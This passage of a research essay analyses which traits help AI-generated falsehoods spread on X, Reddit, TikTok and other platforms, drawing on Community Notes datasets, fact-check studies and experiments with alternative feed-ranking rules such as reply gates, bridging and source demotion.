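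This objection is much weaker when the real audience is also a model. Gao and colleagues' ranker stands in for the chatbots that choose between web pages, and they confirmed that the pages it ranked highly were usually the ones it cited when it wrote an answer. El and Zou make a similar point about online shopping, where one person's software may soon read sales pitches written by another person's software. Someone producing content for a model can test thousands of variants on a copy of it before publishing anything.

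## Which traits should spread in synthetic falsehoods, and do the ones seen online have them?

Retelling experiments, models of competing content and X's published ranking weights give some idea of which false posts should spread. The table lists seven forecasts based on this evidence. Each compares false synthetic posts that differ in only one trait.

| Trait | Forecast | Basis and its strength | What would refute it |
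|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and negativity | Bad news gets more reposts than neutral news | Retelling and sharing experiments; fairly strong for bad news, mixed for threats | Negative posts draw no more reposts per view than neutral ones |
| Social and moral content | Posts about what people did to each other beat impersonal posts on the same subject | Retelling chains; good for memory, weak for sharing | Adding a culprit or a victim brings no extra reactions |
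| Surprise | One or two strange details beat none, and also beat many | Memory experiments; moderate for memory, weak for feeds | Reactions don't change as posts get stranger, or never stop rising |
| Vivid imagery | A false claim does better with a striking picture or video than in words alone | Cheap video and ranking by viewing time; an argument, not an experiment | The same claim draws as many reactions without the picture |
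| Confident, unsourced prose | Copies lose their hedges and sources but no reach | Retelling by people and by language models; strong for the loss, weak for the reach | Copies keep their sources, or posts with sources reach more people |
| Believability | It raises belief much more than it raises likes and reposts | Fay and colleagues' experiments with written messages; moderate | Reactions rise as steeply with believability as belief does |
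| Fit with group identity | A fake does best among people whose side it flatters or whose rivals it attacks | Audits of X and the model of ranking by likes and shares; moderate | People on the side under attack repost it just as often |

Posts on a real platform differ in many ways at once, so platform data can test these forecasts only roughly.

### AI-made falsehoods on X

Most of the relevant data come from Community Notes, where X users write corrections that appear once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 misleading posts that had received such a correction between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model, Gemma 3, to identify corrections that referred to AI-generated content, and counted a post as AI-made if it had at least one. By this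 measure, 6,024 posts (7.3%) were AI-made. They also used Gemma to label the posts themselves, based on the text and any pictures or video.

| Share of posts | AI-made | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Neutral | 27.1% | 17.7% |
| Positive | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
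| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| With a picture or video | 87.3% | 69.6% |

The AI-made posts also spread further. After adjusting for the content labels and for account features such as age and number of followers, Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-made posts drew 15.9% more reposts, 19.3% more likes and 12.3% more views than other misleading posts. The differences in reposts and likes were only slightly larger than the difference in views, so the AI-made posts seem to have drawn more reactions mainly because more people saw them, not because viewers reacted more readily. But reposts also bring in viewers, so the data can't show whether the larger audiences or the extra reposts came first.

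### Less negative, yet more widely shared

Among all the misleading posts, negative ones drew 26.5% more reposts and 12.0% more likes than neutral ones. Positive posts also drew about 14% more reposts than neutral ones. The less negative group's better performance doesn't contradict the forecast, because the forecast is about which posts succeed, while the 60.6% is a measure of what makers supplied.

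The difference in tone between the two groups is also too small to matter much. Give a neutral post a value of 1 for reposts, a negative post 1.265 and a positive post 1.145. The average for AI-made posts is then

(0.606 × 1.265) + (0.271 × 1) + (0.124 × 1.145) = 1.18

and the average for the others is 1.21. The milder tone should therefore cost AI-made posts only about 2% of their reposts. Pictures and video more than make up for this. Posts with a picture drew 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with a video drew 46% more. Since more of the AI-made posts had one or the other, the same calculation gives them a gain of about 5%.

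Neither figure explains the 15.9% difference that remains after adjusting for tone and media. Drolsbach and colleagues suggest that future research look at emotional appeal, visual realism and novelty. Some of the difference may also come from how posts entered the sample.

Negative posts had more reposts than neutral ones but 9.7% fewer views. They had about 40% more reposts per view, so the forecast passes its test, but a maker paid by the view would have earned slightly more from neutral posts. X's penalty for predicted reports and other negative feedback may have reduced the negative posts' views.

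The results for imagery are similarly mixed. Videos did better on every measure, while pictures drew more reactions but fewer views. Drolsbach and colleagues also did not compare striking pictures with dull ones, so their results don't show whether vividness matters.

### More likes than argument

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) introduces CONVEX, a larger dataset from the same system. It contains 66,135 image posts and 86,131 video posts, each paired with a note criticising it, up to January 2026. A post could enter the dataset because a single user had called it misleading, since notes did not need raters' approval. Keywords and a language model sorted the posts into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned media (real pictures or footage with a false description).

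Chrysidis and colleagues call a post viral if its total of likes, reposts and replies is in the top 1% for its month and type of media. For each category c, they calculate

V(c) = P(c | viral) / P(c)

which is the category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts in the dataset. A value of 1 means that the category goes viral exactly as often as its numbers would suggest.

| Category | Images | Videos |
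|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

AI-generated images made up 16.3% of the image pairs, so a value of 1.56 implies they made up roughly a quarter of the viral ones. Miscaptioned pictures still accounted for more than half. The monthly values fluctuate because the top 1% is only about twenty images a month, but AI-generated images were overrepresented among them in most months.

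Because the total adds all reactions together, it is mostly a count of likes. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, likes outnumbered reposts by seven to one. Chrysidis and colleagues therefore also measured the balance between reactions with an index,

E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2z(likes)

where each z is the number of standard deviations by which a post differs from that month's average, after taking logarithms. A post that is one standard deviation above average on all three reactions scores 0. If it is above average only on likes, it scores −2. AI-generated posts scored lower than miscaptioned ones, so their popularity came more from likes and less from reposts and replies. The index combines reposts and replies, so it can't show which of the two was scarcer.

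This pattern fits pictures that people enjoy but have little to say about, whereas a real war photograph with a false caption gives them something to dispute. Having few replies does not necessarily lower a post's ranking on X, because extra likes can make up for it.

CONVEX is only partly independent of Drolsbach and colleagues' dataset. Both come from notes on X, and they cover two of the same years.

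### What users' flags leave out

Users can flag only the posts they notice, and they notice popular posts more easily. The posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' sample had more than 168 billion views, an average of about 2 million each, compared with an average of 2,108 in Li and Gao's collection of election posts. Samples of flagged posts therefore consist largely of successful ones, which is a problem for studying what makes posts spread.

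Flagging can even create a difference in average views where none exists. Suppose AI fakes and other false posts are equally popular, with nine in ten posts of each kind getting 1,000 views and one in ten getting 100,000. Users flag half of the widely seen posts of each kind. Among the little-seen posts, they flag 10% of the ordinary falsehoods but only 1% of the AI fakes, which are harder to recognise. The flagged AI fakes then average about 85,000 views, and the other flagged posts about 36,000. Adjusting for followers or topic would not remove this difference, because it comes from which posts users flag.

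Something like this may well happen on X. In CONVEX, AI-generated posts took longer to receive their first note than miscaptioned posts did. AI-generated posts that never spread widely may therefore often have gone unnoticed, though nobody has measured how many did.

The most convincing fakes are probably missing too, since a fake that fools everyone gets no note. This would make synthetic falsehoods look less believable than they are. Drolsbach and colleagues' sample is especially open to this bias because it includes only posts with a correction that people with different views found helpful, and such people are most likely to agree about obvious fakes. Gemma's labels may add to the problem because the researchers told the model that every post had been flagged as misleading, so its rating doesn't measure how many viewers were fooled.

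Other evidence suggests that AI-made falsehoods are not inherently hard to believe. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) reports an experiment in 27 European countries. According to Politis' *Can You Trust What You See Online?*, participants took nearly half of the AI-written headlines to be real, a slightly higher share than for human-written headlines. They were also more inclined to trust and share AI-written headlines that referred to real events. However, the experiment tested headlines in a survey, while the posts on X were mostly pictures and videos.

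Some posts also end up in the wrong group. About 40% of CONVEX's notes on AI-generated images don't explicitly mention AI, so a method that relies on the note's wording will count some AI fakes as ordinary misinformation. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit community that judges whether media are real, mentions the opposite mistake, a systematic bias towards calling authentic media AI-made.

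Neither dataset contains accurate posts for comparison, so the data can show how one kind of falsehood performs against another but not whether the feed favours falsehood. An AI-made picture might gain just as much when attached to an accurate claim as to a false one, in which case the advantage would come from AI imagery rather than deception.

### Finding posts without waiting for flags

Vincent and Crisan randomly sampled posts in four European countries, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Fact-checkers then judged every post in the sample. Health was the largest subject of AI-generated misinformation on both TikTok and YouTube. In Drolsbach and colleagues' sample from X, health made up only 3.8% of the AI-made posts.

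Part of this gap comes from the design. Vincent and Crisan searched for five subjects, including health, and filtered out entertainment and celebrity gossip, so their sample could not have shown the same lean towards entertainment. The platforms also differ. But users may also be slow to flag health fakes, which can look ordinary. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback found TikTok accounts that used AI to imitate real doctors, including a weight-loss specialist and the surgeons who host the podcast *Talking With Docs*. The accounts generally did not label the videos as AI-generated, and they could attract large followings. A doctor giving calm advice is neither surprising nor obviously negative, so a forecast based on those traits alone would miss such fakes.

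Vincent and Crisan also compared accounts that repeatedly post misinformation with credible accounts of similar size. The misinformation accounts got about ten times as much engagement per post on X and eleven times as much on YouTube. These gaps are far larger than the 7% that Mosleh and colleagues found by comparing posts from the same account. The studies define quality differently, but much of the tenfold gap probably comes from who posts and how they write rather than from the falsity of any one post.

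Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and checked 500 of the posts for deepfakes, which they define as generated or manipulated media that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Of the 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", 43 were deepfakes. Across the whole sample, the deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views and a mean of 8 million, because a few had far more views than the rest. The study gives no comparable figures for other posts, so it can't show whether deepfakes got more views.

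Experts miss fakes too. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs, and they acknowledge that they may have missed the most sophisticated examples. Five posts they had not identified as synthetic carried a platform's AI label.

For *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) used software to label 5,660 image posts from five Reddit communities, including r/politics and r/conspiracy. Posts labeled as misinformation but not as having AI imagery had an average score of 35,567, based on users' votes. Posts with both labels averaged 22,991, and posts labeled only as having AI imagery averaged 1,809. Among posts labeled as misinformation, those with AI imagery therefore got less engagement, the reverse of the result on X.

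Chauhan and colleagues got a different result when they grouped posts that shared the same image. Groups with both misinformation and AI-imagery labels averaged 27 posts, compared with 2.6 for misinformation alone and 5.1 for AI imagery alone. Part of this difference may arise because a larger group has more chances to contain a post with each label. The labels are also noisy. The misinformation classifier agreed with human judgement on only about four in five of the titles the researchers checked.

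The Reddit and LinkedIn results both count slightly against the negativity forecast. On Reddit, posts with positive wording did better. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found that an author's more positive posts drew more engagement than the same author's other posts. Most of those LinkedIn posts were presumably accurate, though, and people on a professional network have reasons to be cheerful in public. Negativity may therefore help on X but not on every platform.

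### Prose, strangeness and group loyalty

In the LinkedIn data, posts with a link also drew 17% less engagement than the same author's posts without one. An increase of 0.1 in a post's AI score, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with an 11.9% lower chance of including a link. Writers who leave out sources therefore seem to lose no engagement and may gain some. But a platform might limit the reach of posts with links because links lead users away from the site, and many links are advertisements rather than sources. Nobody seems to have compared false synthetic posts with and without hedges, so the half of the forecast about hedges remains untested outside the laboratory.

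Most evidence on surprise and social content comes from examples. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examines 112 fact-checks by the charity Full Fact of content that was, or may have been, made with AI. The most viewed item, with more than 11 million views, was an image of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey. The image fits the surprise forecast because it has one absurd detail in a realistic street scene, but a single success can't confirm the forecast without a count of similar images that failed to spread.

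More than half of the 112 items misrepresented what well-known politicians had done or said, often by imitating their voices. Thirty items announced invented charges, fines or limits on personal freedom, such as a £750 fine for using the heating after 9 pm, and more than half of these also misrepresented politicians. Many of the thirty used similar backgrounds and voiceovers, which suggests a common maker or makers who copied a template. Both groups fit the forecasts for social content and threat. However, Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking, so its list would leave out harmless AI-made content such as images of kittens.

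Drolsbach and colleagues' topic labels give weak support from a much larger sample. Misleading posts about crime, which usually involve both a threat and a wrongdoer, drew more reposts and likes than posts outside the named topics. Political posts drew more reposts but fewer likes and views.

The best evidence on group identity separates sharing from belief. In *Information battleground*, an experiment published in 2023, participants read negative false stories about Russia (the adversary), the European Union or Tanzania.

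| Subject of the false story | Belief (0 to 1) | Willingness to share (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tanzania | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| European Union | 0.29 | 0.30 |

People believed the stories about Russia and Tanzania almost equally but were more willing to share those about Russia. The difference in willingness to share was small (0.06, about a fifth of a standard deviation), but it was in the predicted direction, and a difference in belief can't explain it.

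Political loyalty may also affect who objects to a fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on real and suspected deepfakes about Sudan and found that reactions depended more on people's politics than on whether the footage was real. Many who rejected a deepfake disagreed with its message but had not noticed that it was AI-generated. A fake that suited their views might well have fooled them. The study covers comments on only a few posts, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

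### Reach and belief

A post can reach millions of people and deceive very few of them. Suppose an absurd fake gets 1 million views and 1% of viewers believe it, while a plausible fake gets 200,000 views and 20% believe it. The absurd fake deceives 10,000 people and the plausible one deceives 40,000. Makers who copy whatever got the most views will copy the absurd one, and the next round of posts will be less deceptive.

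Drolsbach and colleagues' data somewhat fit this pattern. Posts that Gemma rated as moderately or highly believable drew fewer likes and views than posts it rated as having low believability. The rating has faults, but it gives no sign that being convincing helps fakes spread. If this is also true of unflagged posts, selection for reach may produce a lot of spectacle and satire that misleads only a minority of its audience.

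Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues made structured judgements about how much harm each of their 112 items could do, rather than observing what happened. They judged that 46 had substantial potential to cause or contribute to specific harms. In 24 cases, the evidence suggested that too few people believed the claim for it to have those effects. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, they judged that more than half had little or no potential for harm, for example because the subject was trivial or because people who believed the claim could not act on it.

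Falsehoods with small audiences can matter too. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing his defection to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, yet the false claim came up at Prime Minister's Questions in the House of Commons. A ranking by views would have put the video near the bottom.

### Money and influence

Creators who want money can see within hours what works, because platforms show them views and payments. A creator of AI-made Facebook content about the UK told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that he had paid other creators to teach him how to earn money and had watched YouTube tutorials. He also copied protest videos from Twitter and TikTok. Whether viewers believe the content matters to a creator like him only if belief brings more reactions.

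Their content can still be political, because political content can pay. The Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026) summarised a BBC investigation into dozens of connected accounts that used AI videos to portray Britain as ruined by immigration and Islam. Someone in Sri Lanka reportedly ran one of the pages, "Great British People", which claimed to be based in Yorkshire. Its video of an elderly man crying over his pension had more than 1.3 million views. The video combines bad news, a sympathetic victim and an appeal to national identity, so it was likely to succeed according to three of the forecasts.

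Makers who want influence have a harder time learning what works, because no dashboard shows how many viewers changed their minds. They can copy what gets views and hope that viewers believe it, or keep producing whatever their sponsor pays for. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger but that their content remained low in quality. In a summary of the report, Sadek adds that, judging by engagement figures, the campaigns had little success in reaching real audiences. OpenAI similarly describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT and built an elaborate website, with an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia, but appears to have reached relatively few people.

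Low engagement is weaker evidence of failure for these campaigns than for a content farm. A campaign might need to persuade only a few officials or journalists, and Freeman's case shows that a claim can spread from a tiny audience to a national one. Researchers also study the campaigns that someone has caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. The blog post *More Sophistication, Less Slop* argues that Russian and Chinese operators are moving towards accounts that behave more like people and stand out less. Two Six Technologies, which published the post, is a contractor that builds tools for detecting such accounts. If the post is right, the documented failures are a poor guide to undetected campaigns.

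## Would a different ranking score change what wins?

If a platform changed how it turns predicted reactions into a ranking, a different kind of post could get the most views, and makers who copy whatever gets the most views would copy that instead. Researchers have tried several such changes, some in simulations and some on real users. In nearly all of these tests, the new ranking sorted posts that people had made to succeed under the old one. The results are therefore much better evidence of which existing posts each ranking favours than of what makers would produce once they had learned its rules.

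### Requiring replies as well as likes

Under X's weighted sum, a post can make up for missing replies with enough likes. Li and Gao propose a gate that shrinks a post's whole score when the ranker predicts few replies and quotes:

S = S_add × σ((S_slow − θ)/s)

S_add is the ordinary weighted sum, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A post whose S_slow equals the threshold θ keeps half its score. The parameter s sets how sharply that share changes near θ.

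In the earlier example, a picture of a flooded airport scored 0.82 under the 2023 weights and a neighbour's question scored 0.775. Leaving quotes aside, the picture's S_slow is 0.27 and the question's is 0.675. With θ = 0.5 and s = 0.2, chosen for illustration, the picture keeps 24% of its score and the question keeps 71%, so the question wins, 0.55 to 0.20. Even if every viewer were certain to like and repost the picture, it would score only 0.43.

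To test the effect of the scoring rule, Li and Gao rebuilt a simplified version of X's 2023 ranker and trained it on posts about the 2024 US election. They used it to allocate exposure to 2,500 posts linking to low-credibility sources and 2,500 linking to mainstream news, changing only the scoring rule between runs.

They also kept the weighted sum but changed its weights. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74.3% widened what they call the credibility gap, which is the exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of mainstream posts. Low-credibility posts already had less exposure, so a wider gap confusingly means that those posts caught up somewhat.

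Removing likes and reposts from the score achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect. The best set of weights achieved 74.6%, but it ranked posts only by predicted quotes, which no platform is likely to do. Among weights that closely preserved X's existing order of posts, the best achieved 24.3%, and allowing a somewhat looser match raised this to 64.0%. The lower reply weight that X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

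With the threshold at 2, the gate cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 8.1% and raised mainstream posts' share by 6.4%. These figures imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% to just under 41%. This modest change could matter if makers copy posts in proportion to exposure. The gate would then multiply the relative fitness of low-credibility posts by 0.919/1.064, or 0.86, turning an advantage of 1.07 into a disadvantage of 0.92. A feed that started with 10% low-credibility posts would have 7% after five rounds, compared with 13.5% without the gate.

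That calculation assumes the simulation's results would hold on a real feed, and they may not. Li and Gao found no loss of engagement partly because the gate left the top tenth of posts unchanged and mostly reordered the middle. X shows a user about 35 posts from a pool of 1,500 or more, roughly the top 2%. If the gate affected one person's candidates in the same way, that person would see nearly the same feed as before. The simulation can't show whether this would happen, because it allocates exposure to whole posts and doesn't build individual feeds.

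A placebo test raises another doubt. Li and Gao built a second gate that required likes and reposts instead of replies. The original gate's effect on the gap was 37.8 exposures per post, and the second gate's was 12.1 smaller, so the second gate apparently achieved about two thirds of the effect. Mainstream posts in the data have more predicted engagement of every kind, so any rule that exaggerates differences in engagement will help them. The remaining third is better evidence that replies have special value.

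The credibility labels cover only about 2% of the full collection and describe publishers, not claims. When Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts, the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. They found the same pattern in 851 posts with a Community Note, nearly all of them flagged as misleading. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, perhaps because people reply to dispute them. Li and Gao therefore say the gate is not a misinformation detector.

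Adding a second gate lowered misleading posts in the ranking. This gate used a text classifier, software that estimates from the wording whether a claim is misleading. At full strength, it undid the reply gate's effect on posts that rely on quick reactions, but at a low weight both effects remained. The classifier was trained on only 400 posts, so this solution is preliminary. It also requires the platform to judge claims, which the reply gate does not.

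The gate might work better on synthetic pictures than on misinformation in general. In the CONVEX data, likes accounted for more of the popularity of AI-generated posts than of miscaptioned photographs. The gate holds back pictures that people like but don't comment on, though it would affect honest photographs of this kind equally.

### Approval from both sides, or accurate judgement

Bridging-based ranking favours posts approved by people who usually disagree. Polis, an online platform for public consultations, uses a version that sorts participants into groups by how they vote on each other's comments, then ranks each comment by multiplying its approval rates in the different groups. If 90% of one group and 10% of another approve a comment, it scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A comment approved by 45% of each group scores 0.20 and ranks higher, although its average approval is lower. A falsehood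 that flatters one party and insults the other would score poorly under this rule.

Both sides can agree on something false, so Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared bridging with "intelligence-based ranking", which aims to show people posts that will make their collective judgement more accurate. They first had about 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts that nobody could yet check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

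About 1,000 other people then gave their beliefs on each topic, read three posts and gave their beliefs again. Burton and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five ways of choosing the posts:

- Random choice from the twelve posts on the topic.
- Plain engagement, which chose the posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined.
- Personalised engagement, which chose the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
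- Bridging, which chose the posts with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- Intelligence-based ranking, which chose the posts with the most upvotes from the other side and "passes" from the reader's own side, in the hope of finding inconvenient facts that the reader's side tends to ignore.

They then repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition. The table shows how often a group shown the ranking in the column heading did better than a group from the condition in the row heading. A figure above 50% favours the ranking in the column heading.

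| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| The other new ranking | 33% | 57% | 59% |

Both new rankings beat personalised engagement, the condition closest to a commercial feed. But bridging produced less consensus than choosing posts at random, and intelligence-based ranking produced less accurate forecasts than plain engagement. Readers in the plain engagement condition found their posts the least civil and most emotional. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), the later and fuller publication, reports only partial support for both new rankings.

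These percentages aren't tests of significance, because every group came from the same 200 or so people in each condition. Plain engagement also showed everyone the same three posts on each topic, so its success at forecasting rests on only nine posts, and one persuasive post about the stock market could account for much of it. The bridging rule was crude because it considered only how evenly upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives. A post with ten upvotes from each side would outrank one with 200 from liberals and 150 from conservatives.

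Readers whose posts were ranked by personalised engagement ended up with less consensus and less accurate beliefs than readers in the other conditions, but they gave the posts they saw more upvotes and rated them as more insightful. A platform that checked its ranking against likes, or asked users whether they were learning anything, would therefore have chosen the ranking that did worst of the five on consensus and accuracy.

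Ranking by stated preference has the same problem. In Milli and colleagues' audit, re-sorting tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger, but users can't object to a deception they haven't noticed.

### Trials on working platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension changed what 9,386 American users saw on their computers, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation, which compares how people feel about their own party with how they feel about the other.

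| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
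| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted relevant stories from 95 credible outlets | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference in warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

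The researchers did not measure whether the posts people saw were true. Their closest measure was a quiz in which participants judged whether five recent headlines were real, two of which the researchers had altered. None of the rankings improved scores, including the one that filled up to 15% of the feed with credible news. Five questions per survey make a coarse test, but the result does not support the hope that better feeds quickly make people better at spotting false news.

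Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking as its proponents describe it, but its ratings came from GPT-4o-mini rather than from Republicans and Democrats. The model estimated how valuable an average member of each party would find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a post qualified with at least 3 from both. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates against people's opinions, so the weak result may be due to the estimates as much as to the idea of bridging.

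William Brady and colleagues tested a different approach on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* describes the trial, published in *Nature* in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American users each received one of three feeds, assigned at random. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest first, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme and unusually prolific accounts.

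The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and up to nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

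The two descriptions differ on how the diversified feed achieved this. According to Northwestern, it lowered the probability of toxic posts, while according to Kellogg Insight, it only made certain accounts less prominent and did not moderate content. If the software acted on toxicity directly, the drop in toxicity is partly built into the design. If it acted only on accounts, the drop is more interesting because it means that a small number of people were responsible for much of what the engagement feed amplified.

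The Bluesky users did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. By contrast, Facebook and Twitter users in the earlier experiment wrote less toxic posts when toxic posts were hidden from them. Bluesky's left-leaning user base or the trial's short length could explain the difference. Neither write-up reports whether the amount of false content differed between the feeds.

### Moving known sources down

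Demoting publishers with a poor record acts on accuracy more directly. Researchers working with the search engine DuckDuckGo measured how this affects clicks. Their experiment covered more than 463,000 pages of search results in ten countries. Every page was for a query about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and contained a link to a Russian state-affiliated outlet with a record of publishing falsehoods. The software moved those links down on some pages, chosen at random.

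Moving these outlets down by about eight places cut the share of pages on which users clicked one from 5.84% to 2.90%. Moving them down by about six places cut it by nearly 30%. Users were not significantly more likely to leave without clicking anything, so DuckDuckGo seems to have lost little. Panels warning about Russian claims did not significantly change clicks to these outlets. A box of news stories increased clicks on news by 40% but did not significantly reduce clicks on misinformation.

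This is the strongest behavioural result described here, and it is consistent with the 2020 Facebook experiment, whose ranked feed also penalised poor sources. In both cases, someone had to decide in advance which publishers to penalise. The method works on a well-known state broadcaster with a fixed address, but does little about a new page or a synthetic picture with no link.

### What makers would supply next

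If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, makers would start looking for whatever did well under it. The table lists likely results, predicted from the rules because no one has observed them in a trial.

| Ranking | Deceptive content that could still win |
|---|---|
| Reply gate | Fakes that invite an answer, including ones with obvious mistakes that people want to correct |
| Bridging | Falsehoods that both sides enjoy, such as AI-generated soldiers or rescued animals |
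| Intelligence-based | Claims that one side upvotes in an organised way, so that the ranking shows them to the other side |
| Stated preference | Pleasant fakes that viewers take for real |
| Compassionate language | Invented personal stories told in a gentle tone |
| Less weight for prolific accounts | The same material spread over many accounts |
| Demotion of poor sources | New sites and pages, or posts without links |

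Li and Gao expect their gate to be hard to manipulate because a reply takes more effort than a like. That is less true now that language models can write a thousand plausible replies in minutes. A maker may not need fake replies, either. If the maker of the flooded-airport picture adds the caption "Does anyone know which airport this is?" and the predicted probability of a reply rises from 2% to 4%, the picture's gated score rises from 0.20 to 0.60, and the picture beats the neighbour's question again. Wu and colleagues found that AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn already ask for comments more often than other posts do.

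Facebook's experience also suggests caution about replies. From 2021 it reduced political content by doing roughly the opposite of what the gate does. ETCentric's *Facebook Decides to Curtail Political Content in News Feed* quotes product director Aastha Gupta as saying that Facebook was giving less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and more to how likely they were to give negative feedback. Facebook apparently saw predicted comments on political posts as part of the problem, whereas Li and Gao treat a predicted reply as a sign of thought.

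Rankings that rely on a language model give makers another way to game the score. Under Diverse Approval, a maker would need a high score from GPT-4o-mini, and could test any number of drafts on it before publishing one. In the *CHASE* simulation, the features that raised an item's rank became a poorer guide to quality once makers copied them, and the same may happen here.

Adaptation can also improve content. Facebook changed its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour informative posts by news publishers. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print content and estimated that the changes increased the amount of substantive political news the newspapers posted by about 30%.

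*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven American newspapers. The online headlines used more partisan language and were more negative. In July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. The slant of online headlines promptly moved closer to that of print, but their emotional tone did not. Editors seem to have changed only what the new ranking had stopped rewarding.

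Shen also modeled readers, newspapers and Facebook's ranking. The model implies that Facebook could remove roughly 90% of the extra online slant by no longer giving slanted posts additional weight. This figure depends on the assumption that newspapers add slant online only to gain reach. The shift in headlines after the announcement is firmer evidence, though slant is different from falsehood, and content farms lack a newspaper's reputation. People who generate videos by the dozen should respond at least as quickly as newsrooms with editors and house styles did.

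The trials of new rankings could not have detected such responses, however long they lasted. The 9,386 people in Stray and colleagues' trial were a tiny part of the audience on three very large platforms, so no maker had reason to notice them, even though six months is plenty of time for a YouTube channel to change its subject or presenter. Stray and colleagues say that their design could not measure effects on creators, and they expect those effects to make the benefits larger. They may be right about political hostility, but the effect on deception is less clear because a maker can adopt a kinder tone without becoming more truthful.

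A platform could test this by randomising makers instead of viewers. It would apply the new score to everything a random half of accounts published, tell those accounts, and compare the accuracy of the two halves' posts some months later. The two halves would still compete for the same viewers, which would complicate the comparison, and makers with several accounts might land in both. Changing the ranking one country or language at a time would avoid some of these problems.

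### Would a platform adopt a different score?

Changing the ranking seems to reduce the time people spend on platforms by less than the companies might fear. In Stray and colleagues' trial, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. In the earlier experiment, hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by 1.3 minutes, or 9.2%, so for similar users a reduction of 0.37 minutes would be a little under 3%. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there.

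Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X, while the other four alternative rankings appeared to increase it. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts users had not chosen to follow. The ranking that combined less toxicity with more compassionate language reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' reported experience, which makes it the easiest of the five to recommend to a company.

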